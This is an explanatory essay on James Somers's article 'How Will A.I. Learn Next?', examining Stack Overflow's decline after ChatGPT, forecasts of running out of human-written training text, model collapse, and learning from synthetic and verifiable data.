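# James Somers's "How Will A.I. Learn Next?": where AI gets its knowledge as human-written data runs short

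## What Somers argued in 2023

James Somers's article "How Will A.I. Learn Next?" appeared in *The New Yorker* in October 2023. It is about large language models ("models" for short), programs that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot that runs on one. Models got much of their knowledge from public websites where volunteers write for one another, and Somers asks what they will learn from if chatbots draw people away from those sites. He answers that future models may produce their own material or get it by questioning people, but that questioning people could make public knowledge private. He says AI companies should credit their sources and keep people writing.

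Somers is a programmer as well as a writer. In November 2023, *The New Yorker* published his essay "BEGIN END", titled "A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft" online, on whether coding will last as a valuable skill. In November 2025, it published his "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", on whether models can think.

This account of the 2023 article is based on published summaries. The fullest is Best of AI's *How Will A.I. Learn Next?* (2023), while Sumability's *The AI Knowledge Paradox* is much shorter. Both are unsigned, so details found in only one call for some caution.

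### How a model learns from text

A model is a very large set of numbers, called connection weights, that determine which word it predicts will come next in a text. Training sets these weights. A program feeds the model the start of a passage that a person wrote, say "The capital of France is", and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer, "Paris", is the next word in the passage. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make "Paris" more likely and the other words less likely, and moves on to the next passage. *Process vs. Product*, an essay on why such systems still fall short of general intelligence, puts the number of repetitions in the trillions.

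The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right word. At *p* = 0.2 the error is about 1.6, and at *p* = 0.9 it is about 0.1. Training lowers the average error over all the training text. Text suits this method because nobody has to label the answers, since the right answer at each point is the next word in the text.

The method also limits the model to what people have written down. A software company's manual describes how a program should behave, but users find out how it breaks, on which machine and after which update. A model that learns from text can learn about these failures only if a user writes about them.

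### Stack Overflow and the open web

Somers begins with Stack Overflow, a site programmers often turned to. In his opening paragraph, excerpted in RealClearBooks' *How Will A.I. Learn Next?* (2023), he describes how two prominent software developers, Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky, created the site in 2008 to turn programming questions and answers "into a kind of multiplayer game".

Programmers had poor alternatives at the time. Spolsky (2008), in *Stack Overflow Launches*, complained that a Google search for a specific problem brought up forums full of people who were just as stuck, a site that hid its answer behind a subscription, an answer for Windows 3.1 that no longer worked, and a page in Japanese. The new site was meant to avoid these problems, and Atwood wrote in *Introducing Stackoverflow.com* that its ultimate aim was to add to the world's stock of good programming knowledge.

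Users posted narrow questions, other programmers answered them, and readers voted the posts up or down. An upvote earned the writer ten points. Points brought privileges, such as editing other people's posts, and useful contributions also earned badges. Somers says users were motivated by "a mix of altruism and glory". By 2011 they had answered 92% of the site's questions, with a median wait of 11 minutes. By June 2025 the archive held more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers. A small minority of users wrote much of this, and around 2013 only 8% had answered more than five questions.

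The archive is a knowledge commons, a body of knowledge that many people add to and anyone may use. Its Creative Commons licence lets others copy the posts if they name the source. Taft (2008), in *Stackoverflow.com to Deliver Programming Expertise*, reported Spolsky's promise that the site would be free to ask, answer and read, and free for search engines to index. Indexing gave Google useful pages to show and brought Stack Overflow visitors, some of whom stayed to answer questions. The visitors also had commercial value, because the plan from the start was to combine the questions and answers with job listings, as Spolsky (2018) recalled in *The Stack Overflow Age*.

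### From answer boxes to chatbots

Google began to weaken this exchange well before ChatGPT. According to Best of AI, Somers traces the problem to the OneBox, a panel that shows an answer on Google's results page. Someone who wants to know the second-largest metropolitan area in Quebec reads "Quebec City" in the box and has no reason to open the page it came from.

Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, named the problem the paradox of reuse in *The Sum of All Human Knowledge in the Age of Machines* (2015), the opening talk of an Oxford workshop on Wikipedia. The paradox is that a service that answers questions with a site's content damages its own source, because it reduces the visits that keep the site supplied with new content.

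Two years later McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, tested part of this. They built a browser extension that silently removed Wikipedia material from Google's results pages. In their first study, 22 people from a university community ran it on their own computers for two to three weeks. Of the participants' 298 visits to Wikipedia pages, 84.5% came through Google. Google also depended on Wikipedia. Participants clicked on something on 26.1% of the results pages that showed Wikipedia links, but on only 14.0% of those where the extension hid them.

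The second study tested the boxes. The researchers paid 224 online workers to look up seven pieces of information each, and examined results pages that offered both a link to Wikipedia and a box with Wikipedia's content. People went on to Wikipedia from 11.1% of these pages when the box was shown, and from 20.5% when the extension hid the box and left the link. The boxes also made the source of the information less clear. When they were shown, 52% of participants credited Google with the answer, compared with 9% when they were hidden.

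This is good evidence for the first half of the paradox but no evidence for the second. The workers spent about twenty minutes on set tasks, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone edited an article. The study of ordinary searches had too few cases to establish even the effect on visits, and the Wikimedia Foundation's figures from August 2015 onward showed Google's share of Wikipedia's traffic rising slightly. McMahon and colleagues reported some observers' fear of a "death spiral", in which fewer visitors lead to fewer editors and then to poorer articles for Google to show, but they did not test it.

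Chatbots took the same process further. An answer box copies a few facts or sentences, often with a link to their source. A model blends a vast number of pages in training, so its answer may not come from any single page, and the first chatbots showed no links. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) treats this as an intensified paradox of reuse, because search engines have historically sent traffic to websites, while a model can reproduce a site's information without sending it visitors. According to Best of AI, Somers describes ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot Bard as attempts to ingest the entire web, which might make the web obsolete.

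Nick Vincent, a researcher whose doctoral work grew out of the debate that Taraborelli had started, gave this warning in *The paradox of reuse, language models edition*, published on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Vincent had doubted that models could replace search engines until he spent some time with ChatGPT. If people did switch, he argued, they would see fewer links, and the answers would draw on many more communities than Wikipedia alone. In his example, 100 people search Google for the answer to a programming question, and one of them becomes a contributor to Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. If "answer engines" replace search, that person may never become a contributor.

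The numbers are illustrative, but contributors are rare. Vincent cites a rough 2011 estimate by Benjamin Mako Hill that 99.98% of Wikipedia's readers never edit. The loss to the site also depends on which visitors leave, which the example leaves open. If visitors of every kind leave at the same rate, halving the number of visitors also halves the number of new contributors. But the first to leave could be people with easy questions who would never have written an answer, and then the site would lose a smaller share of its contributors than of its traffic. Stack Overflow is less protected than Wikipedia in this respect, because a question there is itself a contribution. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead leaves nothing on the site for others to answer or find.

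In *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, a post of February 2026, Vincent and Pham recount how chatbots gained web search after Somers wrote and could then show links, which returned the design problem to where it had stood with answer boxes. They also distinguish two causes that the paradox tends to combine. A chatbot competes with a site for people's limited attention, and would do so even if it had never used the site's content. Separately, it may use that content without attribution. Links remedy the lack of attribution but do much less about the competition for attention.

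### The argument in steps

The following is a reconstruction of Somers's argument from the summaries, and the wording is not his:

1. Models learned much of what they know from public sites that people filled with their own knowledge.
2. Chatbots that run on these models draw people away from those sites.
3. People then write less new public knowledge.
4. Models still need new knowledge.
5. So models must make that knowledge themselves, or get it from people in another way.

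Nobody seriously disputes the first premise. The second can be measured, and INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports a 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms where people had restricted access to the chatbot. A fall in activity on one site isn't enough to establish the third premise, because programmers who stop posting there might publish the same discoveries on another site, and then the commons would not have shrunk.

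The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. The old archive remains when people stop adding to it, and much of what a model needs hardly changes. Vincent and Pham separate a stable component of the data, such as English grammar, from an unstable one. A model can still use Stack Overflow answers from 2015 for anything that works as it did then. The argument therefore applies most strongly to recent and changing knowledge, such as the faults of a program released last month, and applies little to a model's grasp of English or arithmetic.

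The conclusion follows only if nobody repairs the public sites. Somers evidently thinks they can be repaired, since he ends by asking the AI companies to do something about the problem.

### Where new knowledge might come from

The summaries describe three possible sources. One is the conversations people already have with chatbots, which Sumability lists as new training data. For example, a programmer might paste in an error message, try the suggested fix, report that it failed, and try another. A Stack Overflow thread would have recorded much the same exchange, but this record is on the chatbot company's servers.

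Another is synthetic data, which is training data made by a model rather than by people. According to Sumability, such data may eventually replace human knowledge, and Best of AI also mentions models that generate their own knowledge. Of the three, only synthetic data could do without people, if it worked well enough.

The last and most unusual idea Somers considers is a model with something like curiosity, which would work out what it is missing and put targeted questions to people who might know. Models lack the drives that steer human learning, such as curiosity and boredom. In training, they take whatever text they are given, whereas a person who notices a gap in their knowledge may ask someone. Both summaries report this idea, which makes it one of the better-attested parts of the article.

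Here Somers's argument also moves beyond whether models will run short of data. Suppose the curious model asks an engineer about an obscure fault, gets the answer, and can then help the next thousand customers who have the same fault. That solves the supply problem in the fourth premise, but the answer is now in one company's model, where other companies can't index it and readers can't look it up, vote on it or correct it. Best of AI describes this as a possible shift from public knowledge to private accumulation, and reports Somers's concern about the power that a few systems would have if they held the sum of what people know. Public repositories such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow could decline even as the models improved, and Somers does not find that outcome acceptable.

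Somers proposes that AI companies attribute the information they use and encourage people to keep producing knowledge, instead of treating them, in the words of Best of AI, as "mere stepping stones". Attribution is easier to carry out but probably less effective. In McMahon and colleagues' comparison, every results page linked to Wikipedia, and the boxes still halved the visits. Attribution gives contributors credit, which matters on a site where people contribute partly for recognition, and it gives curious readers a source to visit, but most readers who already have their answer will not visit it.

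Vincent suggested that chatbots might point their frequent users to the communities behind the answers, though he admitted this could feel heavy-handed. He also suggested that AI companies might set aside part of their profits for those communities. OpenAI was already working with the image library Shutterstock to pay artists for their contributions to its image models. But Wikipedia's policy forbids payment for edits, and payment conflicts with the spirit of volunteer work in general, so Vincent proposed giving the money to a community as a whole, for instance to build better tools for Reddit users.

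## Whether chatbots emptied Stack Overflow

Programmers asked 109,120 questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes both figures from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's database. The tool listed another 808 questions for the first 24 days of October. The site's busiest month was March 2014, with about 207,000 questions.

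The counts depend on when someone runs the query, but the differences are small beside a fall of 99%. For December 2025, Tangermann's *AI Has Basically Killed Stack Overflow* gave 3,607 questions, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gave 3,314, and Cornelißen gave 4,166. The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count can shrink as people remove posts, though it is less clear why a count would grow. Older months have had longer to lose questions to deletion, so the true fall is probably a little larger than it looks.

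The timing of Stack Overflow's decline fits Somers's premise that chatbots draw people away from sites like it, but the site was already shrinking when ChatGPT appeared, and some of the later decline would have happened anyway.

### A comparison with four other sites

To separate the two, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared Stack Overflow with four question-and-answer sites that ChatGPT was less able to replace. Their study, published in 2024 as *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, is the source for the 25% fall mentioned earlier.

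Two of the four sites, Mathematics and Math Overflow, cover university and research mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics at the time, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams. The other two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, but people there could reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

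The comparison sites stand in for what would have happened to Stack Overflow without ChatGPT. Suppose that posts fall by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 10% on the other sites over the same weeks. Stack Overflow has kept 70% of its posts and the others have kept 90%. Since 70/90 is about 0.78, Stack Overflow has lost 22% relative to the others. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The researchers applied it to weekly data from January 2022 to May 2023, with this equation:

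log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × exposure + error

Exposure is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The site effect accounts for lasting differences in size between the sites, and the week effect accounts for anything that affected all of them at once, such as a holiday. β is the remaining change specific to Stack Overflow after the release.

This result can be read as causal only if Stack Overflow would otherwise have kept moving in step with the other sites, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers checked that the sites had moved together before ChatGPT's release, and their result held when they allowed each site its own long-run trend. Without that allowance, ChatGPT could appear to have caused a site's faster decline even if the site was already declining faster than the rest.

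They estimated β at −0.163, an average fall of 15% over the six months (1 − e^−0.163). The preprint's estimate was 16%, based on data going back to 2019. In both versions the effect grew as people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. The 15% average is not very precise, as its standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24%. For questions alone the estimated fall was 10%, and the evidence for it was weaker.

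Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat the 25% as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, counting questions and answers, fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. The paper equates this with more than five years of the earlier decline, but at the rate it reports, 7,000 fewer weekly posts each year, a drop of 20,000 would take about three years.

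Other evidence also suggests that chatbots reduced posting on Stack Overflow. Posts about Python and JavaScript, two of the most widely used languages, fell more than the site's average. In general, the more projects a language had on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the more its posts fell (a correlation of −0.45). Models had seen the most text about these languages and could answer questions about them best. Burtch and colleagues used a different method and found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. A May 2023 survey of 89,184 developers is weaker evidence. Those who used ChatGPT were 2.7% less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar people who didn't, but the survey cannot establish which habit led to the other.

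The researchers also asked whether ChatGPT had removed only the poor questions. If so, the remaining posts should have earned better votes. They looked at each post's votes five weeks after it appeared and found no lasting change. Votes are a limited test of quality, though, since readers may upvote an easy question because they have the same problem.

The causal estimate stops in May 2023. Later models were better at mathematics, and some were available in Russia and China, so the four sites no longer served as a comparison. By May 2024 weekly posts on Stack Overflow were down to 30,000. There is no estimate of this quality for most of the decline since then.

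### The decline before ChatGPT

Many users blame the site's moderators for its decline. Stack Overflow was meant to be a reference with one good copy of each question, so moderators closed duplicates and removed questions they thought poor. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the decline to 2014, when the site became much more efficient at closing and removing questions. Its writer stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. By 2018 the company agreed that it had a problem. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a former contributor's history of the site, cites a vice-president, Jay Hanlon, who wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist.

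Posts fell from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, but the decline is less closely linked to moderation than the complaints suggest. March 2014 was the busiest month, but PPC Land's yearly totals stayed above two million until 2017 and peaked in 2016, well after the supposed turning point. Questions also rose for a few months in 2020, when programmers suddenly had to work from home, and then fell faster than before. One user whom Tangermann quotes thought that most common problems already had an answer on the site, which would reduce new questions however the moderators behaved.

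The decline sped up after 2022, which is harder to explain without chatbots. The yearly number of questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, from 2.18 million to 1.34 million, and then by 92% over the next three years, to 108,981 in 2025. Strict moderation had been around for years, so it would have had to suddenly become far more off-putting to explain the faster decline.

Moderation was suddenly disrupted once, in June 2023, when the volunteer moderators went on strike over the company's instructions about AI-generated posts. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg cites the strike as a reason not to attribute the whole fall after 2022 to AI. But the strike began after the period that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues analysed, so it cannot account for the 25% decline they found. It ended that August, and the number of questions still halved between 2023 and 2024.

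The two explanations also reinforce each other, because programmers who already had a reason to leave after years of closed questions could now turn to ChatGPT. A friendlier site might have kept more of them, but it would still have been slower than a chatbot.

### Harder questions, but far fewer of them

The fall in questions would matter less if the ones programmers stopped asking were only those with well-known answers. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million questions from November 2020 to November 2025. Four trained people sorted a sample of questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. A language model then did the same for 54,600 questions about Python, 30 for each day of the period.

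Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The change is too large to be sampling error, even though each week's sample is only 210 questions. The labels are a bigger worry, because all four people agreed on only 124 of the 324 questions they sorted, and the researchers checked the model against those 124, which were presumably the clear cases. A second measure, which counts the decision points in the code people posted, also rose, but by only about 5% relative to its earlier trend.

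So difficult questions did become a larger share of the total, but their number fell steeply. Han and colleagues' conclusions that difficult questions became "more common" and that complex knowledge "persists" are true of the shares, not the counts. The rough calculation below applies their Python shares to the whole site, using 100,000 questions a month for early 2023 and Tangermann's 3,607 for December 2025.

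| Difficulty | Early 2023 | December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33,500 | 240 | 99% |
| Intermediate | 53,300 | 1,270 | 98% |
| Advanced | 15,000 | 1,900 | 87% |

The columns do not add up exactly because the published shares do not. The fall in advanced questions hardly depends on how the questions were labeled. Even if every question in December 2025 had been advanced, there would have been 76% fewer advanced questions than in early 2023. By September 2026, when there were 969 questions of all kinds, the fall would be at least 94%.

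One kind of question did increase for a short time. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who called a question novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, while questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%. Novel questions are not necessarily hard, since a beginner can ask something simple about a new combination of tools. The increase cannot have lasted, because the whole site now gets fewer questions a month than the increase alone.

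The company disputes the gloomy reading. In a reply of October 2026, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces, it argues that people have changed how they reach knowledge, and that the knowledge itself has not disappeared. It adds that developers report asking more advanced questions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives some support for continued use. Although 64% of respondents visit less for simple questions, 16% visit more to check the sources of AI answers. This is a fair defence of the archive, which people and models can still use, but a visitor who checks an old answer adds no new knowledge. In an earlier post about its traffic, Stack Overflow had expected AI tools to bring "a surge of new problems to be solved and questions to be asked", but no such surge reached the site.

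### What the easy questions were for

An easy question that someone has already answered adds little to a knowledge commons. Moderators spent years closing such questions, and the archive loses nothing if a chatbot now answers them. But some easy questions are new, such as how to install a program that came out last month, and at first nobody has written down the answer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates were only about 3% of posts.

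Sharma thinks routine questions also generate the site's traffic, and that a programmer who arrives with a simple problem may stay and later answer someone else's. After ChatGPT's release, experienced users' answers fell more than their questions did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering had become less worthwhile because fewer people would see the answers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes a further loop, in which the site's answers get older because fewer questions are asked, and older answers bring fewer visitors from search engines.

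The evidence on who left first is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time users, 22% among people with 11 to 100 earlier posts, and 15% among those with more than 100. Burtch and colleagues instead found a sharp fall among new users. A University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were disproportionately likely to leave, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Either way, newcomers soon left. Before ChatGPT, first-time users alone wrote about 9,500 posts a week, roughly ten times the number of questions the whole site received in September 2026.

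Losing the easy questions may therefore have helped drive away the hard ones, but none of these studies followed beginners to see how many became experts who answered others. A simpler explanation for the loss of hard questions is that models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, so programmers could increasingly take difficult problems to chatbots too.

### Wikipedia, Reddit and other places to write

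Somers's next premise, that people then publish less of what they know, concerns more than one website. Wikipedia has suffered much less than Stack Overflow. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell 8% over a year, while total visits rose because of crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. A fall in reading need not mean an equal fall in writing, but Han and colleagues cite research in which the growth of both views and edits stalled, especially for articles on subjects that chatbots could readily cover.

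Han and colleagues cite research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people discuss almost anything. They infer that chatbots replace the exchange of knowledge but not the company of other people. That may be right, but Reddit's stability would also be expected if Stack Overflow's moderators were to blame for its decline. Techzine contrasts Reddit's more relaxed attitude with Stack Overflow's insistence on a limited number of good questions.

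Reddit's holding steady also doesn't show that Stack Overflow's questions moved there, since a large move should have made Reddit grow. Some programmers may now ask on the public discussion pages that many software projects keep on GitHub, where the answers remain part of the commons. The Pragmatic Engineer expects developers to keep helping one another in places such as Discord servers and WhatsApp groups. People still write the answers there, but search engines usually can't find them, so other programmers with the same problem usually can't either.

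## Whether models can learn from text they write themselves

Somers's fourth premise, that models still need new knowledge, can mean two things. Developers may need more text of any kind, because larger models learn best from larger collections. Models may also need particular facts that nobody has written down yet, such as a bug in software released last month. A shortage of text is easier to measure than a shortage of facts, and researchers had already forecast a text shortage when Somers wrote.

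### How much human text is left

Researchers count training text in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. The data stock is all the public human-written text that could be used for training. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated its size and asked when training sets would grow to match it. They revised the paper heavily in 2024.

The 2022 version, the one available when Somers wrote, forecast that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, before 2026, while lower-quality web text would last until between 2030 and 2050. Research published in 2023 supported a later date for high-quality text by showing that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than hand-picked collections, and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times.

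The 2024 version starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues used ranges instead of single figures and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then made two adjustments. Much of the web is junk, and they judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without making their models worse. Repetition works the other way, since going over the good text several times is worth about as much as having three to five times more of it. With middling values for both, the usable stock is:

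510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 10 trillion words, or the text of 100 million books, for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens after four more years and pass 400 trillion a few months later. This is why the median date is 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032.

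The date when the text runs out depends less on the size of the stock than the wide interval suggests. If training sets keep growing 2.4 times a year, a stock ten times larger would last only another 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding the text on social media and in private messages would delay the date by about a year and a half, but they call such use a grave violation of privacy. Many developers also train small models on more text than their size calls for, because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run, and this could make the text run out a year sooner.

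The growth rate matters more. Training sets have grown because computing power has, and the usual rule is that the best amount of text rises with the square root of the computation. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, reported in November 2026 that the computation used to train leading language models had grown five times a year since 2020. The square root of five is about 2.2, so demand for text would keep growing at roughly its old rate if developers used all that computation for training on text. They now use some of it for other kinds of training, which would slow that growth by an amount outsiders can't easily check, because leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets. The forecast was still in use in October 2026, when *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, gave the same range of 2026 to 2032.

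If Stack Overflow's 60 million questions and answers average 200 tokens each, which is a guess, they total 12 billion tokens, or about one part in 40,000 of the indexed web. The posts were useful for training models because of their subject matter. An AI developer could therefore solve the shortage of text completely and still have a model with no information about last month's software.

### Copies of copies

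Models could easily write enough synthetic data to make up for the shortage of human-written text. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues point out that this is 36.5 trillion words a year, close to their estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

The best-known objection is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose rare content and accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and published a later version in *Nature* in 2024.

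Suppose that one text in every 1,000 mentions a rare printer fault. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 texts, and the next model learns only from those. Each text has a 99.9% chance of leaving the fault out, so the chance that all of them do is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the second model can't learn about the fault, and neither can any model trained on its output. If some of the texts do mention the fault, it could still disappear in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. A fact that appears in one text in ten has almost no chance of disappearing this way, so the models can still seem competent on common subjects after losing rare facts.

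Real models also make mistakes of their own, which later models learn. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They gave each model the same passage about medieval church building to continue, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. But when they kept 10% of the original articles in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

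Gerstgrasser and colleagues took this further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that developers don't normally throw away their human text each time they train a model, so the realistic test is to add synthetic data to what is already there. For linear regression, a simple statistical model that allows an exact calculation, they worked out the error in both cases. If each round's output replaces the earlier data, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times what it was after the first. If the output is added to the earlier data, the error is multiplied instead by

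1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times as large if new data replaces the old, and 1.55 times as large if the data accumulates. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly, getting steadily worse when synthetic stories replaced the originals but not when synthetic stories were added to them.

The open web mostly accumulates text, with new pages joining old ones rather than replacing them, but between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, according to estimates that Villalobos and colleagues cite. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on Stanford's yearly AI Index, reports that more than half of new online content may now be AI-generated. A developer with saved copies of older pages can limit the damage, so collapse looks avoidable for any company that preserves its human-written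 text.

Keeping the human text preserves old knowledge, such as somebody's description of a printer fault, but it doesn't reveal faults that nobody has described.

### What synthetic text adds to training

A large controlled comparison supports a modest view of synthetic text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on ordinary web text, synthetic text, or mixtures of the two. The synthetic text was either web pages that a model had rephrased or textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch.

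Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on web text. Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text did much better, and with larger amounts of data they reached the same error five to ten times faster. Models trained only on textbook-style text were noticeably worse at predicting many kinds of real writing. The researchers saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but they saw some of the patterns expected from collapse with textbook-style text. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so the results are limited evidence of what happens over many generations.

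The difference between the two kinds makes sense, because rephrasing can turn a rambling forum thread into a clear question and answer while keeping the facts its writers supplied. A textbook written from scratch contains only what the model already knew, with its gaps and mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that, across the field, synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It describes better data and the training that follows pretraining as more promising. One of its examples is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer connection weights than xAI's Grok 4 and comparable results on several benchmarks.

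A gain of this size would only delay the shortage. Nobody has shown that rephrasing makes human text go five times as far at the largest scale, but even if it did, training sets growing by a factor of 2.4 each year would use up the gain in less than two years.

### Answers that a program can check

Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check whether the model's output is right. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for attempts that score well. For a mathematics problem, the model might write 16 solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. For code, a program runs what the model wrote against a set of tests. Training then adjusts the connection weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

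In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek clearly demonstrated that a model can learn from text it writes itself. The company further trained a pretrained model on problems with checkable answers, without showing it any worked solutions by people at this stage. The share of problems the model solved on the first try rose from 15.6% to 71% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American contest for high-school students.

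This gain came from checking the model's answers, and copying them could not have produced it. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem one time in ten. If it learns from everything it writes, nine-tenths of its examples are wrong, and its success rate stays the same on average. If a program removes the wrong answers first, nearly all of the remaining examples are right. The check adds information because its result depends on arithmetic or on how a computer runs the code, not on how likely the model rates the answer. Each pass or fail supplies at most one bit, but a computer can run millions of checks.

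The method needs some successes to start from. A model that never solves a problem gets nothing to learn from, which is the basis of a serious objection. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when given hundreds of attempts. The training seemed to make models better at finding answers they could already reach, without widening the range of problems they could solve and perhaps even narrowing it.

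The answers a model could already reach include ones it produces very rarely, and these become useful when a computer can check the results. If a correct proof turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a program can pick it out, so nobody has to read all 10,000. The model can then learn from that proof and start its next search from a better position, so pretraining on human text does not necessarily set the limit.

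Mathematics gives the best evidence of how far this can go. The free version of ChatGPT struggled with high-school mathematics in early 2023, and by 2026 AI systems were solving open problems in research mathematics. Nobody had written those solutions down, so the systems cannot have copied them. The improvement shows that models could produce at least one kind of new knowledge while people were leaving Stack Overflow. It had several causes, including larger models and longer reasoning, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

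Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of training because answers can be checked. Villalobos and colleagues thought in 2024 that synthetic data showed much promise in checkable subjects such as mathematics, programming and games, but that it was unclear whether this success would extend to ordinary language, where checking is harder. A history essay, for example, can't be tested by running it, as code can. A second model can grade the essay, but it learned from much the same text and may make the same mistakes.

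### The limits of scaling in 2026

In November 2026, a panel of experts addressed the data shortage in the third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years. The report uses "scaling" to mean building AI with ever more computation and data. The first of the panel's main conclusions listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) is that scaling powered the chief advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the leading work toward reasoning and toward computation done while a model answers.

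Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the data constraint is a shortage of new, high-quality material. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The same conclusions describe AI as already transforming mathematics and software development, fields "believed to be beyond its reach".

These conclusions fit together if the shortage changed how developers improve their models without stopping the improvement. Villalobos and colleagues had forecast that the use of public human text could not keep growing at the same rate beyond the decade, but that developers would probably find a way around the limit. Predictions that progress would stop have a poor record so far. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announces a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, asks why people in the field underestimated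 how far scaling would go.

### A bug that nobody has written about

New facts about the world are a harder test than mathematics because a model can't work them out by reasoning from old text. Suppose that a month after a model's training ended, a company releases a library, a package of code for use in other programs. The library reads spreadsheets but treats any with exactly 65,536 rows as empty. The manual doesn't mention this, and no user has noticed it yet.

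A model can't learn about this bug by writing more text. It may know that 16-bit counters return to zero at 65,536, since programmers have often described that mistake, and it may guess that the new library has the same problem. But it could make the same guess about a thousand other libraries, most of which work properly. Training on a million such guesses would make the model more confident, but it wouldn't teach the model which libraries have the bug.

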